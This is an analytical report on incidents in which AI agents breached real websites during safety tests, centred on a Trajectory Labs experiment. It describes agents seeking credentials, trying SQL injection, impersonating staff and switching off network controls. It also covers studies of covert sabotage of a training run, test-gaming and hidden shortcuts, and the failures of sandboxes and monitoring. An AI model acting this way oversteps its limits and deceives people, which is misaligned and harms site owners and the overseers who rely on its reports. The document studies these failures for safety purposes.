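In the clearest example, one agent posted a way past the protections on the deliberately vulnerable copy, and another agent used the message to obtain credentials and open a page. This is the only case in the coverage in which an agent obtained credentials. They came from the copy, so the case is consistent with Epoch's statement that the agents accessed no private data.

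The first agent found a weakness and passed it on, which had no obvious benefit for its own task. The second agent, which followed the suggestion, may have been more inclined to follow advice than to attack a site, because a note in a shared cache could look like documentation left by the testers. The wording of the note would help settle this, since "I got in this way" is harder to mistake for official guidance than a bare list of steps.

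Some agents also tried to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to tell people from software. 凤凰网 doesn't say whether the CAPTCHA was on the copy, Epoch's live site or another site. An attempt on the copy would have affected nobody outside the experiment, but on a real site the agents would have been trying to bypass the owner's attempt to keep automated visitors out.

### The isolated run and the halt

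For the last run, Trajectory Labs moved the agents into an isolated environment with no internet connection. The environment included a simulated network restriction that appeared to keep the agents offline. Agents tried to switch it off, but doing so would not have connected them to anything because the restriction was only a simulation. The press accounts don't report how many agents tried or whether any succeeded.

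An offline agent that needs somebody else's unpublished answers can report that it has no internet access, make the answers up, or try to reconnect. The simulated restriction made reconnecting look possible.

These attempts are in one respect clearer evidence than the returns to the live site, because a network restriction is much harder to mistake for a fault than a failed connection is. An agent might still mistake the restriction for a setting it was free to change. People who use coding agents often expect them to fix their own network problems, and an agent has less reason to think a control is off limits if it can reach the control and hasn't been told to leave it alone. It would help to know how the environment described the restriction.

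Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November and published its account eleven days later. GeekWeek presents the suspension as a response to the whole series of unauthorised actions, including the isolated agents' attempts to switch off restrictions. The isolated run was the safest because its agents could not reach anyone outside, so it seems unlikely to have led to the halt on its own.

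### Real target, internet access or neither

The three settings differed in what the agents could reach and whom they could harm.

| Setting | Internet access | What some agents did | Contact with Epoch's live site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live site | Yes | Looked for credentials and logs, tried SQL injection, posed as staff | Yes |
| Local copy | Yes | Obtained credentials from the vulnerable version, or left to find the real site | Only by those that left |
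| Isolated environment | No | Tried to switch off a simulated network restriction | None |

Moving from the live site to the copy tests whether the behaviour depends on a real target. The agent that took credentials from the copy suggests that the behaviour doesn't, but only if that agent knew it was on a copy. If it thought the site was Epoch's, it believed it was breaking into a real organisation. The agents that recognised the copy and left seem to have cared a great deal about having the real site, which fits their task, because somebody else's copy is a poor place to look for Epoch's official answers.

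Models have left simulated targets for real ones in other tests too. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a cybersecurity evaluation in which the firm gave its fictional target company a name that happened to match a real web domain. The instructions included the simulated target's addresses inside Irregular's own network. In the vast majority of runs the models stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful they tried to get into the real domain without being told to. The press accounts of the October agents are less specific about frequency, saying only that "some" left the copy.

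Taking away internet access tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Some agents tried to remove the restriction instead of just reporting that they were offline, so isolation alone was not enough to make them all behave well. Agents worked around limits in all three settings, and this tendency seems to need neither a real target nor an internet connection.

The tendency is broad, though. Hunting for a password, finding another route to a public page and switching off a network control are different acts, and an agent that does one might not do the others. The settings also differed. Only the first run is known to have had a hotline, only the copy is known to have had planted weaknesses, and the simulated restriction appeared in the last run. Trajectory Labs seems to have changed the environment mainly to protect Epoch, which was the right priority but makes the runs hard to compare. A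 cleaner test would give every agent the same vulnerable copy in a sealed environment and the same amount of time, and would tell only half of them that it was a copy.

### What recognising the copy implies

An agent could notice that a website is a copy from something as ordinary as an unfamiliar address or a missing page. It is harder to know what the agent concluded from this.

The model may have understood that it was being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and they usually worry that a model will behave better when it knows it is being tested, and so look safer than it is. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. In October the agents that spotted the copy then evaded a restriction, so if they knew about the test, knowing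 did not make them more careful. It might have made them less careful if they thought the real site was also part of the exercise, as Gemini did with three companies' websites in May.

Or the agent may have concluded only that its source was not authentic. A person who wants official figures and lands on an unofficial copy of a government website will look for the original, without suspecting an experiment. I think that is enough to explain why the agents next went to the real site, where the official answers would be.

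 An agent that believed everything around it was a test would have had less reason to prefer one site to the other.

This second reading also makes it harder to excuse the agents as Google excused the May intrusions, by saying that a model had mistaken real sites for simulated ones, because these agents had told the two apart. But there is also less to excuse, since visiting a real public website is not an attack.

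Other tests have found models making the opposite mistake. In its own incidents, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. According to the paper that Willison quotes, the AI Security Institute was uncertain how far the model in its July tests recognised that it was acting against real people. The October agents picked up signs that their surroundings were not real and, like Claude, reached a conclusion that allowed them to carry on with their task. Models may be quicker to notice evidence that helps them continue, though a few incidents are not enough to establish this.

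Transcripts could help decide between the two readings. The most useful part would be between an agent's first doubt about the copy and its first request to the live site, including any reasoning it wrote down. A remark that the site looked like a test environment would support the first reading, and a remark that the copy might be out of date would support the second. Readers would also need the full prompt for each run and the exact text each block returned, to see whether the agent had any sign that the live site was off limits. The transcripts of agents that stayed on the copy are just as important, since some of those agents may also have recognised the copy and decided to stay. The transcript of the agent that took the credentials is equally important because it might show whether the agent knew whose they were.

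Even complete transcripts might not show whether an agent suspected a test, because a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that influences it.

There is a precedent for sharing such material: Redwood Research reports that OpenAI gave outside investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. Trajectory Labs probably has fewer to share. Even if it ran 80 agents in each of four runs, with one transcript per agent, it would have only 320.

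## Whether the instruction, the model or the test explains the behaviour

There are three main explanations for what the agents did. The instruction never to give up may have caused it. Gemini 4 Argon may have a general tendency to put its goal above unstated limits. Or the agents may have thought they were in a game or a test, where breaking into a website harms nobody.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the instruction caused the behaviour, users can protect themselves by writing better prompts. If the model is at fault, Google has to fix it. If the agents thought they were playing a game, their behaviour is a poor guide to how they would treat a website they believed was real, and the concern becomes how often they mistake a real website for part of a game.

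Trajectory Labs could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time.

| Change | If the order caused the behaviour | If the model puts goals above unstated limits | If the agents thought it was a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the order | Misconduct nearly disappears | Misconduct falls, but some agents still go too far | Little change, unless the order made the task look like a test |
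| Add "use only public pages" | Misconduct falls if agents had read the order as permission | Misconduct falls sharply, because the limit is now stated | Hard to predict, since agents may treat the rule as part of the game |
| Give the same prompt to other models | They behave much like Argon | They differ widely | They differ according to how readily they suspect a test |
| Convince the agents that the site and its staff are real | Little change | Little change | Misconduct nearly disappears |

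The order to "never give up" could have affected the agents in two ways. They might have read it as permission to do whatever the task required, in which case one more sentence about public pages should have prevented most of the improper behaviour. Or it might simply have kept them running. Once an agent has searched the public pages several times, most of the options it hasn't tried are improper. It then needs an acceptable way to stop, such as an instruction to report any problem it cannot find.

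More than one explanation can be true, and then we can't divide the blame neatly between them. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that 50 percent of Argon agents attack the site when given the order and 10 percent attack without it, while the figures for another model are 5 percent and 1 percent. Dropping the order would prevent 80 percent of the attacks by Argon agents, and keeping the order but switching to the other model would prevent 90 percent. These shares add up to 170 percent because most of the attacks needed both the order and the model.

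### What happens when researchers change the prompt

Some of the best evidence on instructions comes from programming. In *ImpossibleBench* (October 2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini altered the automatic tests for tasks from two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, so that the tests contradicted the written specification. If the specification asks for a function that adds two numbers, an altered test might require it to return 6 for 2 and 3. An agent can pass only by cheating, perhaps by editing the test or by writing code that returns 6 for those two inputs, so the researchers could treat the pass rate as a cheating rate. OpenAI's GPT-5, a leading model at the time, cheated on 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks in one version of the benchmark.

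On the LiveCodeBench puzzles, telling GPT-5 to stop and report any conflict between the tests and the specification cut its cheating rate from more than 85 percent to about 1 percent. Prompt wording helped much less on SWE-bench, whose tasks come from real software projects, but letting the model flag a task for a human reduced its cheating there from about half of the tasks to under a tenth.

Trajectory Labs ordered its October agents not to stop, which is almost the opposite of the permission to stop that GPT-5 had when it behaved well. The order therefore probably increased the misconduct, though the effect may not be the same size as it was for GPT-5. A model might readily cheat its user by editing a test file in its own workspace and still balk at attacking a stranger's website.

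*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (December 2025), by Li and colleagues, separates the effects of obedience and pressure more directly. It contains 40 scenarios in which an agent has a multi-step job and a performance target. Each scenario comes in two versions. In one, the instructions command the agent to do something improper. In the other, they don't, but breaking a rule makes the target easier to hit. Comparing the two shows whether a model misbehaves only because it is too obedient or also chooses to misbehave under pressure.

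Trajectory Labs' prompt falls between the two versions, but is closer to the pressure version. The company told the agents to persist, which is a stronger instruction than a performance target, but as far as the press accounts show, it did not tell them to do anything improper.

The evidence closest to Argon comes from Google DeepMind's *Gram*, published in May 2026. *Gram* uses an AI auditor that starts from a short description of a workplace and simulates the rest, including the user's messages and the results of the agent's commands, while the Gemini model under test does the work. Across the 17 scenarios, Gemini models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 percent of runs, and in up to 8 percent with an auditor built for red-teaming.

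The researchers also built an "investigator" agent that looks for the causes of misbehaviour by changing a scenario and rerunning it. In one scenario, a Gemini model had to summarise a budget spreadsheet containing a recommendation to replace it, and it sometimes acted to preserve itself. When the investigator removed a sentence about wiping the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the sabotage rate fell from 6.2 percent to 0.2 percent. The rate fell further when the investigator removed phrases that described the agent as powerful and its environment as a sandbox (a sealed-off place for running software safely).

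*Gram* reports that sabotage tends to fall close to zero in realistic environments without nudges to misbehave. "Never give up" is arguably such a nudge, although it urges the agent towards its task rather than towards sabotage. The finding is reassuring for people who give Gemini models ordinary tasks in ordinary language. It also suggests that many of the October agents would have left Epoch's site alone if Trajectory Labs had left out the instruction.

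But a model that turns to misconduct because of one sentence has a fault of its own, since nobody can keep such sentences out of prompts. People already tell coding agents not to stop until every test passes, and a tired manager may well write "don't come back without the numbers". If one user in a thousand writes something like this, a model with a hundred million users will receive it from a hundred thousand people. Developers can use the sensitivity to wording to help diagnose the fault. Misconduct that appears and disappears with a phrase looks more like bad judgement than a settled hidden aim, which a model would presumably pursue under many wordings.

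### What the order leaves unexplained

The instruction not to give up explains some of the agents' behaviour better than the rest. 凤凰网 reports that the agents kept finding new routes to the live site as Trajectory Labs blocked the old ones, and that the last was a third-party service that fetches web pages. This is roughly what one would expect from an agent given that instruction.

The false identities are harder to explain. The order gave the agents a reason to keep asking, but an agent can ask Epoch's staff the same question just as persistently when it writes as an AI system as when it uses a colleague's name. The agents presumably lied because it seemed more likely to work. Something in the model must explain why it gave more weight to the chance of success than to the wrong of deceiving someone.

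*Gram* describes a similar tendency in earlier Gemini models. The researchers attributed many of the failures to "overeagerness", which took two forms: excessive goal-seeking and excessive role-playing. Goal-seeking is almost identical to the model explanation, since the agent removes an obstacle to the result its user wants without asking whether the user would approve. Role-playing is closer to the game explanation, because the agent behaves as a character in its situation might. Posing as an engineer could be an example of either, and the same model may well be prone to both.

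Different models behave differently in the same situation, as we would expect if the model matters. In the constraint-violation benchmark, Li and colleagues gave 12 models the same scenarios and found violation rates from 1.3 percent to 71.4 percent. Nine of the 12 fell between 30 and 50 percent, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest rate. The results are from late 2025, and Google may have trained Argon, a later model, quite differently. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that any model would do the same under pressure.

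A Gemini model also did badly in a newer comparison, which tested a different kind of misconduct. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) kept the scenario fixed and changed the model, running each of 12 models 20 times. In the scenario, the agent works on a fictional research project at an AI company, where the team plans to train away a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent has objected, and the project lead has told it that the decision is final.

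Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 of its 20 runs, 11 times covertly. In one run it planted a file of zeros that the training program loaded in place of the real data, so the training changed nothing, and the model reported success. It admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked pointed questions. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 intervened covertly once, and the other ten models never did in a combined 200 runs. Several of those ten blocked or altered the work without permission, but they told the team.

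With only 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's true rate of covert sabotage in this scenario could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. The comparison is also somewhat biased against it, because Lynch and colleagues were looking for striking failures and refined the scenario by trying it on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A scenario adapted to another company's model might have shown covert sabotage in a different model instead.

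Gemini 3.1 Pro was also acting against its instructions in that study because it disagreed with them, whereas the October agents were trying to carry theirs out. A model could easily have one fault without the other, since one that cares too much about its task would not obviously sabotage it. In both cases, though, an agent misled people when openness would probably have kept it from getting the result it was after.

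The simplest way to test whether Argon behaves worse than its rivals would be to give Trajectory Labs' exact prompt to models from several companies. The press accounts mention no such comparison, so the answer is unclear.

### Whether the agents thought it was a game

The game explanation has a precedent in the May intrusions. According to Google, a Gemini model mistook three companies' websites for part of its cybersecurity test. That model had good reason to believe it was in an exercise, because it was being tested and its task was to carry out attacks.

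The October agents had weaker grounds for such a belief, but a request for ten problems that nobody can find, with NEVER in capitals, looks odd. A model trained on many artificial tasks might well suspect that this was another. It could then conclude that the website was part of the puzzle and that the testers wanted to see how far it could get.

Suspecting a test can make a model behave better or worse. *Gram* reports that Gemini models usually acted more safely when they recognised a test, but sometimes acted less safely, for instance after concluding that the test measured their ability to deceive and that they ought to pass it. An agent that reasoned this way in October would have seen impersonating an engineer as the right answer.

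Lynch and colleagues checked whether voiced suspicion of being tested was correlated with sabotage. Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that the scenario might be an evaluation, more often than any other model. It covertly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs (58 percent) and in 4 of the other 8 (50 percent). One fewer case in the first group would have made the rates equal. The study therefore offers little support for the idea that suspicion caused the sabotage, but it does not rule it out.

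If the game explanation is right, an agent should stop once it learns that its target is real. By Google's account, Gemini did this in May. The October agents that wrote to Epoch's staff had at least some evidence that the organisation and its people were real, and some of these agents lied to the staff. They could have taken the staff for characters in a game. But if every sign of reality can be explained that way, the game explanation is almost impossible to test from the outside and needs support from the agents' own reasoning. It also doesn't easily account for the agents that distinguished the copy of the site from the original.

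Even if the explanation is right, it is not much of an excuse. Someone who fires a gun believing it is a stage prop can still injure people, and we expect them to check first. An AI agent with internet access should likewise treat a website as real when it isn't sure. Too much caution in a test wastes a little of the testers' time, but an agent that is too bold on a live website may commit a crime.

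Of the three explanations, the test has the least evidence for the first run. The instruction very likely made the misconduct more frequent, and a tendency in the model best explains the form it took.

### Google's own findings on Argon

Google's results from the same month look much more reassuring. Dragan and Popa reported on 13 October that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so. In rare cases during training, it had tried to game its grading. These results alone would not lead a reader to expect some 40 agents to search for a research institute's administrator password two weeks later.

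The two results don't contradict each other, because Google's temptation tests checked for a different fault. Google DeepMind's published work on earlier Gemini models shows how such tests can be built. Researchers give the model an ordinary coding task in which it could also weaken a system that monitors models like itself. The task doesn't require it to touch the safeguard improperly, so a model that does so probably has some aim of its own. In Trajectory Labs' experiment, the temptation came from the task itself. A model that has no hidden aims but is very eager to do whatever its user wants could pass Google's test and fail Trajectory Labs'.

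Google also looked for zeal when it assessed specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. For example, a program might pass its tests without working. The attempts to game grading that Dragan and Popa mention are also specification gaming, and the October conduct is closer to them than to sabotage.

According to the same post, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during one training run. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise a model's written reasoning. In the October experiment, a transcript that doesn't mention a test or a rule is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't take one into account.

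Rates vary even more between tests than verdicts do. Gemini 3 Pro Preview broke constraints in 71.4 percent of cases in Li and colleagues' benchmark, while Gemini models misbehaved in 2 to 3 percent of runs in *Gram*. Differences between the exact models are unlikely to explain this roughly thirtyfold gap. Every scenario in Li and colleagues' benchmark puts the agent under pressure to hit a target, and some versions order it to misbehave. *Gram* tested for intentional sabotage, a narrower category of misconduct.

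A low average can also hide a high rate of misconduct in one scenario. If each of the 17 *Gram* scenarios had the same number of runs and all the misconduct came from one of them, a 3 percent average would mean a rate of 51 percent in that scenario. Judging by the published examples, the real results were not that lopsided. But a model with a low average could still behave as badly as the October agents in a single scenario, and Trajectory Labs may have found such a scenario.

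Even a small chance of misconduct adds up over a long run. Suppose an agent reaches a point every few minutes where it could do something improper, and each time there is a 1 percent chance that it will. After 69 such points, about half of agents will have misbehaved, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 69 times is about 0.5. This treats the chances as independent, though an agent that keeps failing may grow more willing to misbehave. A short test with one such point and a long test with 69 could therefore give accurate rates of 1 percent and 50 percent for the same model with the same inclinations, but only the long test's rate applies to an agent left running overnight.

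### The dispute over "rogue" agents

The arguments discussed here date from the summer and September of 2026, before Trajectory Labs ran its experiment. They mostly concern OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, so they need some adjustment to apply to the October agents.

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, holds people responsible. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, she traces the behaviour to an old problem in machine learning, in which systems find shortcuts that achieve their stated goal but defeat its purpose. The agents in the incidents the article discusses were built to find software exploits, and their testers had put them in flawed or deliberately permissive environments. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says. She argues that talk of an AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions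 that made the harm possible, and that the more immediate danger is people deliberately equipping capable agents to do damage.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies scheming in AI models, sees a fault in the models as well. Agents repeatedly took routes their operators had not authorised, whenever those routes looked useful. Similar behaviour has appeared at several developers, which suggests to him that it is hard to remove and not a quirk of one company's training. He points out that AI companies have not managed to get rid of it despite enormous financial incentives to do so. He also told Scientific American that the science is too immature to show whether such behaviour is inevitable.

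Mitchell's objection is weaker against the October experiment in one respect, because nobody asked the agents to hack. They were asked for mathematics answers, and the API safeguards were on. OpenAI told the AI Security Institute that the tests took place under conditions unlike ordinary use, but that reply is also less convincing here. Mitchell's broader point still holds, because people chose to combine an impossible task, an order never to stop and an open internet connection. Removing any one of the three might have kept the agents away from Epoch's login page.

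The October results slightly strengthen Hobbhahn's argument by adding Argon, another Google model, to the list. The false identities also have an earlier parallel. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, relays a report on OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki to share work. In May some of them edited it under its administrator's name, and one created a lookalike account by replacing a Latin "e" with the nearly identical Cyrillic letter. In both cases, agents impersonated the people who run a website, although the models came from different companies and the tasks were unrelated.

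The fact that the behaviour appears in several developers' models doesn't prove that the fault is fundamental. The companies use similar training methods and set their agents similar tasks, so they may all be making the same correctable mistake. One of the 12 models in the constraint-violation benchmark broke the rules in only 1.3 percent of cases, so at least on that test, a developer had come close to doing what Hobbhahn says the labs can't. A low score on one benchmark is far from a solution, but it suggests that the tendency isn't an unavoidable result of making agents capable.

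Schneier and Raghavan, in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, argue that the problem is the gap between what people say and what they mean. In July they compared agents to the genies of folklore, who grant wishes to the letter. An agent told to save money on a phone plan might cancel it. This behaviour is not malicious, they write, and developers can't prevent it by filtering out bad instructions, because the instructions were fine. They call the size of the gap the "Genie coefficient" and want companies to measure it and compete to reduce it. They expect progress because models have already become much better at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material a model reads.

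The instruction to "never give up" only partly resembles King Midas's wish, which was granted exactly as he asked. Trajectory Labs' agents could not deliver what was asked of them in October, because the answers did not exist. The prompt, as the press reports it, also did not require a false name, even when read literally. The agents went wrong by filling in what the prompt left out with whatever served the goal.

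Schneier and Raghavan also write that nothing measures whether a system does what its user meant. That was a little too strong, since ImpossibleBench had measured one part of it nine months earlier by counting how often a model satisfies the tests when the user plainly wanted something else. Schneier and Raghavan's wider point is sound, because companies advertise mathematics and coding scores far more than scores of this sort.

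Others think the discussion has the wrong emphasis. Moody calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines and obscures the important issues. The opening letter of The Batch's *Who's Responsible for Irresponsible AI?* (2026) describes OpenAI's buggy sandboxing and monitoring as key to the Hugging Face incident, and argues for fixing the bugs and improving the monitoring rather than pausing AI development. Hobbhahn's side would probably reply that better sandboxes keep tests away from the public but don't change the agents' inclinations, and that customers will run the same agents outside any sandbox.

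Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, seek a middle position between two camps. They write that AI safety researchers have mostly treated the incidents as an alignment crisis that will get worse as agents learn to reason covertly, while security practitioners have mostly blamed companies for neglecting basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the practitioners that the incidents are primarily a security problem and that OpenAI failed to take adequate precautions. They agree with the safety researchers that new measures are urgent, because controlling AI agents is an unsolved problem that will get harder as the agents improve.

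They conclude that extra money will probably do more good if spent on control than on alignment. Control means limiting what an agent can do, whatever its inclinations, for example by restricting its access and watching its actions. They also want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

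This position is attractive because people can act on it without first deciding between the three explanations. A network that really cannot reach Epoch's servers protects Epoch whether the agents are overzealous, obedient or playing a game. The weakness is that the position relies on whoever runs the agents to apply the controls. OpenAI has security staff who can build a better sandbox, but Google sells access to Argon to developers who may have no security staff. Some of those developers will connect it to the internet, give it a task it can't do and tell it to keep trying. How the model behaves when nobody has set limits for it matters a lot to those developers and to the websites their agents visit.

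## What Trajectory Labs said it did wrong, compared with three other tests

The controls that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend depend on whoever runs the agents, which in October was Trajectory Labs. In its 13 November blog post, the company admitted faults in its testing procedures. According to 凤凰网, these included running the experiment against an organisation that had not consented and relying too heavily on the model's built-in safeguards without adding its own.

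### The admitted faults

Trajectory Labs wanted to find out whether Argon would misbehave with the API safeguards on, so it could not have known beforehand that the safeguards would hold. But it had nothing else in place to stop the agents from attacking Epoch AI's website if the safeguards failed.

An extra barrier could have been fairly simple. In the later runs the company reconfigured a network proxy, a server that relays the agents' traffic to the internet and can also inspect that traffic. If the proxy had held anything resembling an attack for a person to review, it would probably have stopped at least some of the SQL injection attempts. It would have been worse at catching lies, because a message from someone pretending to be an engineer looks much like a message from a real one.

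When Trajectory Labs moved its tests to a local copy of the site, it left the agents connected to the internet. This also looks like a mistake, and it is harder to defend than anything in the first run, because by then the company had seen what the agents might do, and Epoch had agreed only to tests that stayed on the copy. The press accounts don't list it among the admitted faults, but Trajectory Labs may well have discussed it in its post, since 凤凰网 presents the two faults it mentions only as examples.

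In its advice to other researchers, the company does address the internet connection. It recommends that anyone testing for misalignment use a fully isolated environment, even if the model is already public and the task has nothing to do with cybersecurity. Testers have more reason to be careful than customers who run public models on the open internet, because testers choose prompts that are likely to bring out bad behaviour and then run dozens of agents at once. Since they choose these prompts deliberately, they can also prepare for the result, unlike a customer who writes one by accident.

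Trajectory Labs also wrote that the industry has no common standard for testing capable agents safely, and that it had begun drafting one for experiments like this. The coverage mentions no published draft or date, and doesn't report whether the company has resumed the tests it suspended on 2 November.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) already has guidelines on sandboxing, which recommend fitting the sandbox to the design of the test, and Irregular has promised a white paper on running cybersecurity evaluations securely. A standard from Trajectory Labs could add guidance on tests that aren't about security, where testers have had less reason to expect trouble. It would be more credible if organisations in Epoch's position helped to write it, since a testing company has an interest in rules that keep testing cheap.

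### Consent

Trajectory Labs had reason enough to ask Epoch's permission before running the test. It wanted to see whether agents would turn to malicious means, and it had sent them to Epoch, so an attack on Epoch was one of the outcomes the experiment was designed to detect. The company may have thought it didn't need permission because it had only told the agents that they could search the site, and anyone can read Epoch's public pages, or send an agent to read them, without asking.

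Security testers normally get written permission before they attack a client's systems. The permission sets out which systems they may attack, when, and how. Without it, the same acts can be crimes.

Asking Epoch first would have disturbed the experiment very little. The agents would not have known about the agreement, so it could not have influenced them directly. Epoch could have warned its staff to expect strange messages, or it could have refused and suggested a copy of the site, which the two organisations settled on a day later. Staff who knew about the test might have responded to the agents differently, but they are unlikely to have disturbed the experiment more than the uninformed staff did by setting up a hotline in the middle of the run.

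Epoch could consent only for itself, though. An agent with open internet access can reach almost any website, and one of the October agents fetched Epoch's pages through a third-party service that had not consented.

Consent would also have done little to prevent the three earlier incidents of 2026, at OpenAI, AISI and Irregular, because those testers had not chosen a real organisation as a target and so did not know whom to ask. Trajectory Labs' failure to ask is worse because it knew which organisation it was targeting, but that also makes the mistake easier to avoid next time.

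### What Google was told

Punto Informatico reports that Google knows about the test. The coverage doesn't establish who informed the company, when, or in how much detail, and it includes no public response from Google.

Google monitors how customers use its models, so it could check something Trajectory Labs cannot: whether that monitoring flagged the agents while they were attacking Epoch's site, and whether anyone at Google acted on a warning. If the monitoring missed about 40 agents working on the same task for hours, it could presumably miss other customers' agents too.

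A slow public response would be in character for Google, which took about four months to acknowledge the intrusions by a Gemini model in May.

### Irregular's test of Gemini in May

Irregular tests models for leading AI labs before release. In May it gave Gemini a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to retrieve a piece of information from a defended system. Sabin (2026) explains in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the fictional target shared its name with a real company and that the internet connection was open by mistake. Gemini got into the systems of three real companies.

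Irregular told the AI labs in late July. The same flaw in its test had affected models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the first lab went public on 30 July, according to Irregular. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Google was the last of the four to do so. Google confirmed the intrusions on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal approached it. According to Bot Mutiny, Google said it had not disclosed them earlier because it did not consider them an example of misalignment.

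Whether a model was misaligned or merely confused is a poor test for disclosure. The distinction matters to researchers, but a system's owner wants to know about a break-in either way. Heather Adkins said Google contacted the affected organisations, though Sabin does not give the date.

Part of the delay may have occurred because the problem was hard to spot. Irregular reports that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. But assessing a model takes at least thousands of simulations. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000 and a lab ordered 5,000, the chance that at least one would reach a real system would be about 39 percent.

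Divided responsibility seems to have contributed too. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Irregular and the labs were not fully aligned on procedures and safeguards, so each side expected different things about internet access. Trajectory Labs designed and ran its experiment itself, so a misunderstanding with a client can't explain its mistakes.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July

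The best outside account of the attack on Hugging Face comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark in which each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

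Some of the tasks were impossible by accident, because the weakness they involved did not allow an attack. Agents stuck on these tasks often started looking for ways to cheat, and discovered each other in the process. From 8 July, about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

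The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how ExploitGym's scoring program worked so that they could fool it. They already had a way to produce the correct answers, but they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had no such check. Hundreds of agents therefore attacked another company to get past a check that didn't exist, much as the October agents attacked Epoch for nonexistent answers.

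Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, and OpenAI disclosed a few days later that its own agents were responsible. *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) criticises OpenAI for repeatedly failing to detect what was happening over two months. Agents had been leaving each other messages in the company's infrastructure since May. Trajectory Labs explained itself much more quickly, although its experiment was much smaller.

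OpenAI did more than repair its test environment. It reported a previously unknown flaw to the maker of some software it was using, and gave Hugging Face's teams access to its models to improve their security, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI also began "consciously slowing down research", including work on its Astra model.

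OpenAI also gave the three METR investigators six days on its premises. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, but the investigators took no payment. Press accounts of the October experiment mention no comparable investigation. Epoch's report gives a second account of events on Epoch's website, but not of those inside Trajectory Labs' systems.

### AISI's test in July

AISI had a similar problem later the same month. It was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises, and ran seven models on them 122 times in total. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs, or about 8 percent. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

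In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the models' cyber filters off. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general network monitoring because AISI wasn't monitoring the evaluation itself. AISI notified GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, before publishing its account.

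AISI also reported that in a number of its runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without exceeding its limits. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking, although some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. The institute had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because this had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. So when Trajectory Labs set its impossible task in October, apparently without a rule against deception, there was already evidence that this was risky.

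AISI now wants monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen, and it requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It also concludes that containment should not depend on the model staying within its boundaries voluntarily. Trajectory Labs drew the same lesson about relying on built-in safeguards.

### The four tests side by side

AISI says turning off cyber filters is common practice in frontier evaluations, so the filters were probably off in the OpenAI and Irregular tests too.

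| | Irregular, May | OpenAI, July | AISI, July | Trajectory Labs, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Measure hacking ability | Measure hacking ability | Measure hacking ability | See whether agents turn to malicious means |
| Safeguards | Probably off | Probably off | Off | On |
| Why the internet was reachable | Left open by mistake | Agents broke out of their sandbox | Testers allowed it | Testers allowed it |
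| Who noticed | Irregular and a customer | Hugging Face announced it first | AISI's security team | Epoch AI |
| When those affected heard from the testers or the lab | Date unclear; the labs learned in late July | Date unclear; Hugging Face already knew of the attack | Before publication | The next morning |
| Time to publication | About two months for the first lab, four for Google | Less than two weeks | About a week | Two to three weeks |
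| Harm | Agents entered three companies' systems | Agents breached Hugging Face's systems | None found | No private data accessed |

Trajectory Labs compares well on notification and harm, but the low harm owes more to Epoch's defences than to anything the testers did.
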